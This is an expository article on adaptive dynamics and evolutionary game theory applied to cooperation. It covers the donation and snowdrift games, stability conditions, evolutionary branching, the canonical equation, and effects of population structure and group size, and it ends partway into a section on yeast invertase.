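# Testing with adaptive dynamics whether cooperation is stable, in simple and in structured populations

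## What does it mean for cooperation to invade or to resist invasion?

Adaptive dynamics is a mathematical method in evolutionary biology for predicting how a trait changes over many generations when its benefit to an individual depends on what others do. The method starts with a population in which nearly everyone has the same trait value, called the resident. A few individuals then appear with a slightly different value, called the mutant. If their numbers grow, the mutant invades. A resident that no such mutant can invade is evolutionarily stable. Cooperation suits this method because whether helping benefits an individual often depends on how much others help, and because individuals can help by larger or smaller amounts.

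In mathematical models, cooperation means an action that benefits others at some cost to the actor (Hauert, 2013, *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*). Both cost and benefit are measured in fitness, roughly an individual's lifetime reproductive output. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, also require that natural selection favour the action at least partly because it benefits others. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but elephants do not produce dung for that reason, so producing it is not cooperation.

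West and Griffin study bacteria, which offer some of the clearest examples of cooperation. Many bacteria release siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron, and neighbouring cells can use them whether or not they make any themselves. To test whether such a trait is cooperative, researchers compare two strains that differ only in whether they produce the substance. If it is, the producers should do better when the strains are grown apart, but the non-producers should do better when they are grown together, because they benefit from the substance without using resources to make it. West and Griffin report that such experiments, including some on bacteria growing inside infected hosts, have mostly confirmed that the secreted products are cooperative.

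### The donation game

The simplest model of the problem is the donation game. Each of two players chooses whether to cooperate, which costs the player c and gives the partner b, where b is larger than c. A player who does not cooperate defects: no cost, no gift. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates the game with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks, and who can each donate blood or not. With c = 1 and b = 3, the payoffs to the player named on the left are:

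| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get 2 each. A game with this ranking of outcomes is called a prisoner's dilemma. The public goods game extends the same conflict to larger groups. Each member can contribute to a pot, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally among all members. If five people can each contribute 1 and the pot triples, each contributor gets back only 0.6 from their own contribution, but if all five contribute, each has a net gain of 2.

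Now let a large population play the donation game, with a fraction x of cooperators. Suppose too that the population is well mixed, so that every individual is equally likely to interact with every other. Cooperators and defectors then have the same chance x of meeting a cooperator, and they collect the same average benefit, xb. Only the cooperators pay c. Their average payoffs are

f_C = xb − c for cooperators, and f_D = xb for defectors.

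Defectors earn c more than cooperators at every value of x. Raising b does not narrow this gap, because defectors receive the increase too. In a finite population the gap is slightly wider, because a cooperator cannot be its own partner and so meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* gives the gap as c + b/(N − 1) for N individuals, regardless of how many cooperate. For a hundred individuals with the payoffs above, the gap is 1.03 instead of 1.

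To turn payoffs into change over time, theorists use the replicator equation. It follows the shares of a fixed set of types, and each share grows or shrinks according to how far that type's payoff lies above or below the population average. For cooperators,

dx/dt = x(f_C − f̄), where the average payoff f̄ is x(b − c).

The bracket equals −c(1 − x), so the right-hand side is −cx(1 − x), which is negative whenever both types are present. If a payoff advantage of 1 means a growth-rate advantage of 1 per unit of time, then with c = 1 cooperators fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about nine units. Selection lowers everyone's payoff over this period, and the average drops from nearly 2 to nearly 0.

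Something similar happens in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. During long infections with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, strains gradually stop making siderophores, as West and Griffin recount. The strains that take over can still take up siderophores, and lose this ability only once all the other strains have stopped making them too. The bacteria evidently still need to scavenge iron, because they then switch on a different, apparently less efficient iron-gathering system, whose product other cells cannot exploit.

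### Evolutionarily stable strategies

To use the replicator equation, we must first list the types. A different approach is to suppose that nearly everyone has adopted one strategy and ask whether any alternative would do better. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced this test to explain why males of the same species so seldom fight to kill. In many snake species, for instance, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. The usual explanation at the time was that restraint protects the species, but Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether it could benefit the individual.

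Their rough definition is that a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once most of the population has adopted it, no mutant strategy would have higher reproductive fitness. The exact definition has two parts. Write E(J, I) for the expected payoff to an individual that plays J against a partner that plays I. Then I is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

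or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant meets residents almost all the time, so the first line compares how mutants and residents do against residents. The second line covers ties, where both do equally well. A mutant can still become common in that case by genetic drift, the chance fluctuations from one generation to the next. Once it is common, mutants also meet each other, so residents have to do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

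The article that introduced the clause about ties also gives an example that fails it. Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between five fighting strategies. "Hawk", which always attacks, was unstable, because in a population of Hawks each Hawk averages −19.5, while a "Mouse", which flees at the first attack, averages 19.5. They concluded that "Retaliator", which fights by convention unless attacked and then hits back, is evolutionarily stable. But Mouse and Retaliator behave identically as long as nobody attacks, and all four payoffs between them are 29.0. So Retaliator fails the second condition, and Mice can drift in. On the article's own figures, once Mice exceed 7% of the population, another of the five strategies, which launches occasional test attacks, replaces Retaliator as the main type. The definition has lasted much better than the example, whose numerical result was soon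 questioned, as Leimar and McNamara (2023) mention in *Game theory in biology*.

The donation game has no payoff ties. Defection is evolutionarily stable because a cooperator among defectors gets −1 while the defectors get 0. Cooperation isn't evolutionarily stable, because a defector among cooperators gets 3 while the cooperators get 2.

### Spreading when rare and holding on when common

Those two comparisons use different columns of the payoff table. The right-hand column, where the partner defects, determines whether rare cooperators can spread among defectors, and the left-hand column, where the partner cooperates, determines whether established cooperators can keep defectors out. In the donation game the answer to both questions is no, so they are easy to confuse, but with other payoffs the answers can differ.

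In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If anyone shovels, both get home, which is worth b to each. Doing all the work lowers a driver's payoff by c, and two shovellers split the work equally. With b = 3 and c = 1, a lone shoveller gets 2 and two idle drivers get 0, so rare cooperators spread among defectors. But a driver who lets the other shovel gets 3, while two shovellers get only 2.5 each, so defectors can also invade a population of cooperators. Because each type does better than the other when rare, the two coexist, and Hauert shows that the replicator equation settles at a cooperator share of 1 − c/(2b − c), which is 80% here. The average payoff at that point is 2.4, less than the 2.5 that everyone would get if all drivers shovelled.

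The stability conditions give the same number. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, applies them to strategies that cooperate with some probability, and for these payoffs the stable probability is 0.8. The population could therefore consist of 80% cooperators and 20% defectors, or of individuals who all cooperate 80% of the time.

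The snowdrift game may be closer to nature than the donation game is. Hauert points out that nobody has settled whether the animals or microbes in the best-known biological examples of such dilemmas are playing a prisoner's dilemma. He suggests that some bacteria may be playing a snowdrift game when they make an enzyme that destroys penicillin. A cell gains by making less of the enzyme when other producers are nearby, but needs to make it to survive when there are none.

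The opposite combination is also possible, where cooperation resists invasion once it is common but cannot invade when it is rare. Suppose cooperators refuse to help anyone they know to be a defector, and they recognize a defector with probability w. This is the version of tit for tat in *Evolution of Cooperation*, a set of matrix-game models. With w = 0.5 and the donation payoffs above, a defector among such cooperators averages 1.5 while they get 2 from each other, so defectors cannot invade. A lone conditional cooperator among defectors still helps them half the time, so it averages −0.5 against their 0 and dies out. Cooperation therefore takes over only if cooperators start as more than half of the population. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, had already noted that a game may have more than one evolutionarily stable strategy, and that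 the initial composition of the population decides which one it reaches.

Proving that cooperation is stable does not explain how it arose, and cooperation that can spread when rare may still not take over the population.

### From two types to a range of investments

So far, each individual has either helped or not helped. Real help usually varies in amount, such as how long an animal keeps watch or how much enzyme a cell secretes. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells, for example, make fewer siderophores where iron is plentiful. We call the amount of help an individual gives its investment.

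The 80% result for the snowdrift game comes from a two-type model, so it applies only to a population of full cooperators and full defectors. We cannot use it to work out whether an individual that shovels slightly less than the cooperators would spread, or how a population in which everyone invested about the same could have come to contain two such different types. Adding more types helps only up to a point, because an investment can take infinitely many values.

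Van Cleve distinguishes short-term from long-term evolution. In the short term, selection changes the shares of the types already present until they settle, and the replicator equation describes this well. In the long term, mutation keeps introducing new types, and one of them may disrupt an equilibrium that was stable among the old types. Adaptive dynamics models the long-term process as a sequence of invasions. For each mutant, it computes the invasion fitness, which is the mutant's long-run growth rate while it is still rare among residents.

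When a trait is continuous, the 1973 definition ensures that a population will stay at a certain investment once it is there, but not that a population starting nearby will move towards it. Theorists now check this second condition separately and call it convergence stability. Without it, small mutational steps may never reach an investment level that would be unbeatable once everyone had adopted it. Li Richter and Lehtonen (2023), in *Half a century of evolutionary games*, note that Maynard Smith himself missed this condition in his later textbook, although Eshel and Motro had pointed out the problem in 1981.

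### Populations with structure

Defectors won the donation game because cooperators and defectors met cooperators equally often. Suppose instead that half of all encounters are with one's own type and the rest are random. With the same payoffs, a rare cooperator averages 0.5 while the defectors around it average 0, so cooperation invades. A rare defector averages 1.5 while the cooperators around it average 2, so cooperation also resists invasion. Reversals like this are much of the reason people study structured populations.

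A population is structured when its members differ in ways that affect survival or reproduction, or when some pairs are more likely to interact than others. One kind of structure is by age or life stage. In some animals that breed cooperatively, individuals help to raise offspring that are not their own, and Leimar and McNamara cite a model in which helpers benefit because the offspring later give something back, for instance by defending the territory. Age and stage can change how much a loss or gain matters, even if they don't change who interacts with whom, since a lost breeding season may matter more at one point in life than at another.

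Groups are a second kind of population structure. Bacteria that grow from a few founding cells are surrounded by copies of themselves, so their secretions mostly reach cells that carry the same genes. This is called high relatedness. In laboratory experiments that West and Griffin review, cooperators eliminated cheats when researchers kept relatedness high, but cheats eliminated cooperators when relatedness was kept low.

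The third kind is space. In the simplest spatial models, each individual occupies a square on a grid and interacts only with its four neighbours. In Hauert's simulations, cooperators survive on such a grid by forming compact clusters, even in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as helping does not reduce the helper's own payoff too much. The boundary between groups and space is blurred, because offspring that settle close to their parents have relatives for neighbours. West and Griffin go further and treat "network reciprocity", a common name for the advantage of clustering, as another term for kin selection, the process that favours help given to relatives.

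## How does adaptive dynamics test a mutant?

The test starts with a population in which everyone has trait value x and whose numbers have settled. We then compute how fast a few individuals with another value y would multiply in it. The slope of that growth rate with respect to y, taken at y = x, gives the direction of evolution. A trait value where the slope is zero is called a singular strategy. Two conditions on the growth rate's second derivatives there show whether nearby populations evolve towards it and whether mutants can invade a population that has reached it.

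### The growth rate of a rare mutant

A mutant's growth rate depends on crowding, so the resident population has to settle at a steady size before the mutant is tested. Baar, Bovier and Champagnat (2015), in *From stochastic, individual-based models to the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics*, use a model in which an individual's birth rate depends on its trait and its death rate rises with the number of competitors. Suppose each resident gives birth 3 times a year and dies at a rate of 1 a year plus 0.002 for every resident present. The population then settles at 1,000, where births and deaths balance. A mutant that gives birth 3.1 times a year has the same death rate of 3, so while mutants are rare, their numbers grow at a rate of 0.1 per mutant per year.

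The invasion fitness of a mutant y among residents with trait x, written f(x, y), is the mutant's long-run exponential growth rate, which Metz, Nisbet and Geritz proposed as a general definition of fitness in 1992. A settled population neither grows nor shrinks, so f(x, x) = 0. Metz (2012), in *Adaptive dynamics*, pictures evolution as an uphill walk in a landscape that keeps shifting so that the residents are always at height zero.

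A mutant with negative invasion fitness dies out. One with positive invasion fitness can spread but often doesn't, because it starts as a single individual and may die before it reproduces. *The dynamical theory of coevolution* (Dieckmann and Law, 1996) gives its chance of escaping early extinction as 1 − d/b, where d is its death rate and b is its birth rate. For the mutant above, this chance is only about 3%.

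Lion (2017), in *Theoretical Approaches in Evolutionary Ecology*, shows that in the replicator equation from the previous section, with two types, the mutant's share p changes at the rate p(1 − p) times the difference between the two growth rates. When the resident has settled and the mutant is rare, the resident's growth rate is zero, so the difference is the invasion fitness f(x, y). In a game, payoffs usually stand in for growth rates. For example, *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game* (2016) uses the mutant's average payoff among residents minus the residents' own average payoff.

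### The selection gradient

If y is close to x, invasion fitness is nearly a straight line in y:

f(x, y) ≈ D(x)(y − x), where D(x) = ∂f(x, y)/∂y at y = x.

D(x) is the selection gradient. Only mutants with a larger trait value than the resident can invade where it is positive, and only those with a smaller value where it is negative. If the two types swap roles, y − x changes sign but D barely changes, so the old resident cannot grow back once it is rare. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*, conclude that the mutant takes over. It becomes the new resident, and the test starts again.

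This is already enough to settle the case of help that benefits only the partner. Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli, in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a version of the donation game in which individuals can invest any amount I. The investment costs the giver C(I) and brings the partner B(I). In a well-mixed population, a rare mutant that invests y meets residents that invest x, so it gets B(x) − C(y), while the residents get B(x) − C(x) from each other. Subtracting gives

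f(x, y) = C(x) − C(y).

The benefit cancels, as it did in the donation game, leaving only the difference in cost, which favours whoever invests less. The selection gradient is −C′(x), which is negative at every level of investment as long as cost increases with investment. Investment therefore falls from any starting point until it reaches zero.

In their simulations, Ifti and colleagues use C(I) = 0.7I and B(I) = 8(1 − e^(−I)). A population would do best if everyone invested about 2.44, giving each a payoff of about 5.6. But a mutant that invests 0.01 less than the others gains 0.007, and so does each later mutant that invests 0.01 less again, until nobody invests anything and everyone's payoff is zero. The gradient is still −0.7 at zero, so zero is not a singular strategy, and evolution stops there only because investment cannot be negative.

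### Two conditions at a singular strategy

Other models do have a singular strategy, a trait value s at which D(s) = 0. The straight-line approximation is then flat and gives no direction, so the outcome depends on curvature. Write M for the second derivative of f in the mutant's trait and R for the second derivative in the resident's trait, both taken at x = y = s. A second-order expansion around s also contains a term in the product of the two traits, but since f(x, x) = 0 for every x, M and R determine its coefficient. The expansion then factorizes:

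f(x, y) ≈ ½(y − x)[M(y − s) − R(x − s)].

Both stability conditions follow from this line.

**Evolutionary stability.** When the resident is at the singular strategy s, the formula becomes f(s, y) ≈ ½M(y − s)². If M < 0, this is negative for every nearby mutant, so none can invade, and s is a peak of invasion fitness.

The strategy s is **convergence stable** if a population near it evolves towards it. When the resident strategy x is close to s, the selection gradient is D(x) ≈ ½(M − R)(x − s). This gradient must be positive below s and negative above it, which requires M < R. Geritz and colleagues credit this condition to Eshel (1983), who stated it as a gradient that decreases through zero.

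M < 0 and M < R are separate requirements, and since R can be positive or negative, a model can meet either without the other. These values give one example of each combination:

| M | R | Populations near s | Mutants when the resident is at s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | Approach s | Cannot invade | Evolution stops at s |
| 1 | 3 | Approach s | Can invade | Branching point |
| −1 | −3 | Move away from s | Cannot invade | Uninvadable but unreachable |
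| 3 | 1 | Move away from s | Can invade | Evolution leaves s |

Theorists call the strategy in the top row a continuously stable strategy. The strategy in the third row would pass the 1973 test for an evolutionarily stable strategy, but a population that starts even slightly away from it evolves further away. Dieckmann and Law call this case a "Garden of Eden". A singular strategy that repels can still be important for cooperation because it divides the range of investments in two. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) describes how investment then evolves either to its maximum or to zero, depending on where it started.

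Geritz and colleagues distinguish eight cases because they also consider whether s can invade nearby residents (R > 0) and whether two types near s can invade each other (R + M > 0). At a branching point, M is positive and R is larger than M, so both of these additional conditions hold. The two stability conditions are therefore enough to identify a branching point.

### Reading a pairwise invasibility plot

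When the trait is a single number, a pairwise invasibility plot shows the whole test in one picture. The resident's trait is on the horizontal axis and the mutant's is on the vertical axis, and each combination is marked with the sign of f(x, y). Here is a coarse version for the branching point with M = 1 and R = 3. The numbers are distances from s.

| Mutant ↓ / Resident → | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
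|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | + | + | + | − | 0 |
| **1** | + | + | + | 0 | + |
| **0** | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| **−1** | + | 0 | + | + | + |
| **−2** | 0 | − | + | + | + |

The cells on the diagonal are zero because the mutant there has the same trait as the resident. Each column shows which mutants can invade a given resident. If mutations are small, only the cells close to the diagonal matter. For a resident at −1, the cell just above the diagonal is a plus and the one just below is a minus, so the trait increases. For a resident at 1, the signs are reversed and the trait decreases. Populations on both sides therefore approach s. But the middle column has a plus both above and below the diagonal, so mutants on either side can invade a population that has reached s.

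In a full plot, a second line of zeros crosses the diagonal at the singular strategy. A population's path on the plot is a staircase. Each step goes vertically from the diagonal to a nearby mutant in a plus region, then horizontally back to the diagonal, where that mutant is the new resident.

Reversing every sign in the table makes the middle column all minuses, so nothing can invade s, but residents at −1 and 1 both evolve away from it. This is the plot for the uninvadable but unreachable strategy in the third row of the earlier table. The plot for the continuous prisoner's dilemma is simpler. It has only pluses below the diagonal and only minuses above it, so its staircase only goes down.

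The plot also shows pairs that can coexist. A mutant at 1 can invade a resident at −1, and a mutant at −1 can invade a resident at 1. Each type grows when it is rare, so neither can eliminate the other.

### How a population splits

Once two types x₁ and x₂ coexist near s, a new mutant has to grow in an environment that both of them create. Geritz and colleagues show that its growth rate is then proportional to

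M(y − x₁)(y − x₂).

This is zero at both residents, as it must be. If M is negative, only mutants between the two residents can invade, and they narrow the gap until the population returns to a single type at s. If M is positive, only mutants outside the pair can invade. After each invasion the type left in the middle dies out, so the remaining two are further apart than before. This process is called evolutionary branching, and it offers an explanation, missing from the two-type snowdrift game, of how a population in which everyone invests about the same could come to contain two very different types.

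Selection can lead a population to a trait value where every neighbouring trait does better. Metz compares this to a gold rush. People flock to the spot where someone has found gold, but once enough diggers have arrived, they do better a little further off.

Geritz and colleagues work through an example with three equally large habitats. Young animals land in them at random, and their survival in each habitat follows a bell curve of width w around the best trait value there. The best values are a distance d apart. The only singular strategy is a generalist, which suits the middle habitat best. For this model R − M = 2/w², which is positive whatever the value of d, so the population always evolves towards the generalist. Whether it stays there depends on M, which is positive when the variance of the three best values, 2d²/3, exceeds w², or when d is more than about 1.22w. The generalist then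 gives way to two more specialized types. When d exceeds 2.10w, one of those splits again, leaving a specialist in each habitat.

Branching is impossible if a mutant's fitness changes linearly with its own trait, because M is then zero. This happens when the trait is the probability of cooperating in a game with a fixed payoff table. In the snowdrift example, every mutant does equally well once the population reaches the stable probability of 0.8. Branching can occur when the trait is the amount invested in cooperation, because costs and benefits can then change nonlinearly with the trait.

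### When a stable strategy can still be the start of branching

The classification assumes that the second derivatives are not zero at s. *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points* (Doebeli and Ispolatov, 2010) describes an exception when they are zero. In its model, individuals compete for resources, and competition weakens as their traits become less alike. The population that the environment can support is largest at trait value 0 and declines on either side. The width v describes how far competition reaches across trait values, and the width k describes how quickly the supported population declines away from 0.

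If both curves are ordinary bell curves, the standard result is that the singular strategy at 0 is always convergence stable, and that it is a branching point if v < k and evolutionarily stable if v > k. Doebeli and Ispolatov made the curves flatter at the top by replacing the square in the exponent with a higher power. With a fourth power, M is zero whatever the widths are. The singular strategy is still a fitness peak when v > k, so no rare mutant can invade it. But if v is less than about 1.41k, two types on either side of the peak can coexist, and selection drives them apart. With k = 1 and v = 1.2, they stop evolving at about 0.72 and −0.72.

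Such a pair is hard to establish. Each type can invade the other, but a rare mutant of either type cannot invade the singular strategy between them. Both types must first become fairly common, for example through chance fluctuations in numbers. The exception therefore needs an unusually flat fitness function and some luck, so the usual classification still holds for most models.

In *The transition from evolutionary stability to branching*, Dercole, Della Rossa and Landi (2016) studied what happens when M is slightly negative and gradual environmental change makes it positive. They found that branching can begin before M reaches zero, because a mutation of ordinary size may be large enough to produce two strategies that then diverge. A singular strategy that is only weakly stable therefore resists tiny mutations but may not resist somewhat larger ones.

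### The canonical equation

The stability conditions show where evolution goes, but not how fast. Several theorists had assumed that a trait changes in proportion to its selection gradient, and Dieckmann and Law derived this from the births, deaths and mutations of individuals. For a single trait, their canonical equation is

dx/dt = ½ μ σ² N D(x),

where μ is the fraction of births that produce a mutant, σ² is the variance of the mutational steps, and N is the resident population's size at equilibrium.

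The derivation multiplies the rate at which mutants appear by their chance of survival. Mutants appear at a rate of μN times the birth rate. A mutant that differs from the resident by a small step h has a growth rate of about hD(x), and its chance of escaping early extinction is that growth rate divided by its birth rate, so the birth rates cancel in the product. Each surviving mutant moves the trait by h, so the average change involves h², which gives the variance term. The factor ½ arises because half of all mutants differ in the wrong direction and die out.

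Take the continuous prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 0.7 per unit invested. Suppose there are 10,000 individuals who each give birth once per unit of time, one birth in a million is a mutant, and each mutation raises or lowers investment by 0.01. A mutant then appears every 100 units of time. Half of the mutants invest less than the residents, and 0.7% of those survive, so a successful mutant appears about every 29,000 units of time. Investment takes a hundred replacements to fall from 1 to 0, or nearly 2.9 million units of time. The canonical equation gives the same figure.

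Each replacement in this example takes about 2,600 units, so it ends long before the next successful mutant appears. The equation relies on this separation. Its assumptions are that mutations are rare, mutational steps are small and equally likely in both directions, the resident population is large, and offspring inherit their parent's trait exactly unless they mutate, as in clonal reproduction. The resident population must also settle into the same state whatever its starting numbers. Metz concedes that ecology and evolution are rarely so well separated in nature, but argues that the results are often fair approximations. In the simulations by Geritz and colleagues, new mutants often appeared before the population had settled, and the predicted outcomes still held.

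The canonical equation cannot distinguish a branching point from an ordinary resting point, and only the sign of M shows the difference. Two types can coexist only near the singular strategy s, within a distance proportional to the size of the mutational steps. The equation treats those steps as infinitely small, so this zone shrinks to a point that the population approaches but never reaches.

The equation can also overestimate the speed of the final approach. Close to an evolutionarily stable strategy, fewer and fewer mutants are improvements, because a step of ordinary size may overshoot it. Dieckmann and Law calculated that the remaining distance then shrinks in proportion to time to the power −1/3, much more slowly than the exponential approach the equation gives. In their predator-prey simulations, the measured power was −0.315.

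### Proving the equation from individual births and deaths

Dieckmann and Law's argument was partly heuristic, and mathematicians have since worked out when a population of randomly reproducing individuals follows the canonical equation. The earlier proofs, by Champagnat and Méléard among others, had two stages. The first showed that when the population is very large and mutations are very rare, evolution becomes a series of jumps from one resident trait to the next. The second showed that as the jumps get smaller, this series approaches the smooth path of the canonical equation.

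Mutations must be rare enough for one replacement to finish before the next mutant arrives. In a population of size K, a successful mutant's early growth and the resident's final decline each take a time proportional to the logarithm of K. New mutants arrive at a rate proportional to K times the mutation probability. The mutation probability must therefore be far below 1/(K ln K), which is about one in 92,000 for 10,000 individuals.

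Baar and colleagues pointed out that the proof for the first stage covers a fixed stretch of evolutionary time, while the second stage needs a longer and longer stretch as the jumps get smaller. The two results together also don't show how population size, mutation probability and step size should compare for the equation to be accurate. Baar and colleagues therefore took all three limits at once. This was much harder, because a mutant with a tiny advantage takes a very long time to replace the resident, and random fluctuations have time to build up. They proved that the population still follows the canonical equation, even if unsuccessful mutants appear while a replacement is under way.

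Later work has relaxed the requirement that mutations be rare. Paul (2023), in *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics in individual-based models*, derives the canonical equation and a criterion for branching for mutation probabilities that fall as a power of the population size. *Convergence of population processes with small and frequent mutations* (2023) proves the same equation for frequent mutations in a population of constant size, provided that the mutational steps are small but not too small relative to the population's size. Bovier and Kraut's textbook *Stochastic individual-based models* (2026) reviews some 25 years of such proofs, including extensions to sexual inheritance and changing environments.

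## What does the test say about cooperation in a well-mixed population?

In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, investment falls to zero because the investor gets nothing back from its own help. Much of the help in nature also benefits the helper. A meerkat that keeps watch can save itself as well as its group, and a yeast cell that secretes a digestive enzyme absorbs some of the sugar the enzyme releases. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback analysed such a game, the continuous snowdrift game, in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (2004). A well-mixed population playing it may evolve to an intermediate investment and then either stay there or split into individuals who invest heavily and individuals who invest little or nothing.

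### The continuous snowdrift game

Two individuals meet at random, and each invests some amount between 0 and 1. Both receive a benefit B that depends on their total investment s, and each pays a cost C that depends only on its own investment. An individual that invests y with a partner that invests x therefore gets B(x + y) − C(y). The simplest functions that produce the full range of outcomes are quadratic:

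B(s) = b₁s + b₂s² and C(x) = c₁x + c₂x².

A negative b₂ means that investment has diminishing returns, with each further unit adding less benefit than the one before. A negative c₂ means that each further unit adds less cost than the one before, as when the first units of investment are the most costly.

Subtracting the residents' payoff from the mutant's gives the invasion fitness:

f(x, y) = B(x + y) − C(y) − B(2x) + C(x)

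= (y − x)[b₁ − c₁ + b₂(3x + y) − c₂(x + y)].

Setting y = x inside the square brackets gives the selection gradient,

D(x) = b₁ − c₁ + (4b₂ − 2c₂)x,

which is zero at the singular strategy

x* = (b₁ − c₁)/(2c₂ − 4b₂).

A population approaches x* if D falls as x rises, which requires c₂ > 2b₂. The point x* is evolutionarily stable if the second derivative in the mutant's trait, M = 2(b₂ − c₂), is negative, which requires c₂ > b₂. If 2b₂ < c₂ < b₂, which is possible only when b₂ is negative, the population approaches x* but x* is not evolutionarily stable, so it is a branching point.

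The gap exists because a lone mutant changes a pair's total investment less than a whole population does. If one individual raises its investment by 0.1, its pair's total rises by 0.1, but if everyone does so, every pair's total rises by 0.2 and the value of the next unit drops twice as far. Diminishing returns can therefore be strong enough to hold the population near x* but too weak to stop individual mutants from moving away.

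### Two games with the same singular strategy

Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, simulated two sets of values that both put x* at 0.6.

| | b₁ | b₂ | c₁ | c₂ | D(x) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable game** | 7 | −1.5 | 4.6 | −1 | 2.4 − 4x | −1 |
| **Splitting game** | 6 | −1.4 | 4.56 | −1.6 | 1.44 − 2.4x | 0.4 |

In both games D is positive below 0.6 and negative above it, so investment evolves to 0.6 from any starting point. In the stable game it stays there, because a mutant that invests 0.5 or 0.7 gets 0.005 less than the residents. In the splitting game the same mutants get 0.002 more.

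The difference comes from how the benefit and cost of further investment compare for a mutant. When everyone in the splitting game invests 0.6, the benefit and cost of investing slightly more are both 2.64 per unit. For a mutant that invests 0.7, the benefit falls to 2.36 per unit and the cost to 2.32, so it gains by investing still more. For a mutant that invests 0.5, the cost exceeds the benefit, so it gains by investing still less. In the stable game, a mutant that invests 0.7 faces a benefit of 3.1 per unit and a cost of 3.2, so it gains by investing less.

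Once the population in the splitting game has divided, the two types keep diverging until one invests 1 and the other 0. A full investor then gets 3.44 with another full investor and 1.64 with a non-investor, while a non-investor gets 4.6 with a full investor and 0 with another non-investor. This is the two-type snowdrift game, and the population settles at about 59% full investors. Cooperators and defectors have evolved from a population in which everyone behaved alike, even though individuals meet at random.

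The split makes the population worse off. Everyone would do best if all invested 0.93, for a payoff of 3.46 each. Before the split, when all invest 0.6, the payoff is 3.02. Afterward it is 2.69, although average investment has hardly changed. Full investors give up less payoff per unit invested, because later units reduce their payoff by less than earlier ones. But pairs of non-investors produce nothing, and pairs of full investors gain little from their second unit. Doebeli and his co-authors named this outcome the "tragedy of the commune", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource.

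Full investors and non-investors also coexist in the stable game, with 63% full investors, so considering only these two types would reveal little difference between the two games. But the mixture does not last, because a mutant that invests 0.5 gets 0.125 more than either type. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, showed that in such cases the two types evolve towards each other and merge at the singular strategy. They found merging over a larger range of parameter values than lasting diversity, but that doesn't tell us how often it happens in nature, since real costs and benefits may not be spread evenly over that range. Their analysis also shows that, for quadratic functions, branching is impossible if each further unit of help costs more than the one before.

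Other parameter values produce the remaining outcomes. Raising c₁ to 8 in the stable game makes the gradient negative everywhere, so investment falls to zero, as in the continuous prisoner's dilemma. Lowering c₁ to 2 makes the gradient positive everywhere, so investment rises to its maximum. With b₁ = 3.4, b₂ = −0.5, c₁ = 4 and c₂ = −1.5, the singular strategy is still 0.6, but it now repels. A population that starts below it evolves to zero investment, and one that starts above it evolves to full investment.

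The quadratic functions also determine how extreme the two types become. *The origin of cooperators and defectors* (Hauert 2004) gives an example with a benefit that levels off exponentially and a logarithmic cost. The population still branches, but the type that invests more stops at an intermediate investment, so branching doesn't always end in all-or-nothing cooperation.

### Groups that vary in size

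Animals and microbes rarely interact only in pairs. When spores scatter over patches of ground, for instance, some land alone and others land together. In *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation*, Brännström, Gross and colleagues (2011) extended the game to groups of any size by letting the benefit depend on the group's average investment. They then ran the splitting game with equal numbers of one-member and three-member groups, which kept the average size at two. Investment evolved to 0.6 as before, but the population no longer split.

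A mutant in a group of k individuals shifts the group's average by only 1/k of its own deviation, so the curvature of the benefit enters M with a weight of 1/k². In pairs the weight is 1/4. With equal numbers of ones and threes, a quarter of all individuals are alone and three quarters are in threes, and the average weight is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 1/9 = 1/3. As a function of average investment, the benefit in the splitting game has a second derivative of −11.2, while the falling price of investment contributes 3.2. This gives

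M = 3.2 − 11.2/4 = 0.4 in pairs, and M = 3.2 − 11.2/3 ≈ −0.53 in groups of one or three.

Variation in group size can stop the population from splitting because it leaves some individuals alone, and a solitary individual bears the whole effect of diminishing returns on its own investment. The variation has to be substantial, though. If most groups are pairs and the rest are single individuals and groups of three in equal numbers, the population stops splitting only when these other groups make up more than about 43% of all groups.

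Brännström and colleagues proved that when the payoff is a benefit minus a cost, and depends on group size only through the average, variation in group size always makes branching less likely, and enough variation prevents it. When the payoff is a product, variation can have the opposite effect. Their example is the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*, whose cells gather when they starve and build a stalk that helps to disperse spores. A strain can leave others to build the stalk. In one model, a strain's success is the benefit of the stalk multiplied by a factor that falls as the strain contributes more. Branching then occurs only if the number of strains per stalk varies. We therefore cannot predict whether equal investment will last from knowing only that group size varies.

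### Yeast that digest sucrose

Doebeli and Hauert (2005) argued in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that snowdrift games may be common in nature, although theorists had paid them much less attention than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best-studied candidate is baker's yeast. It grows best on glucose and fructose, and when it has only sucrose, its cells secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two sugars.

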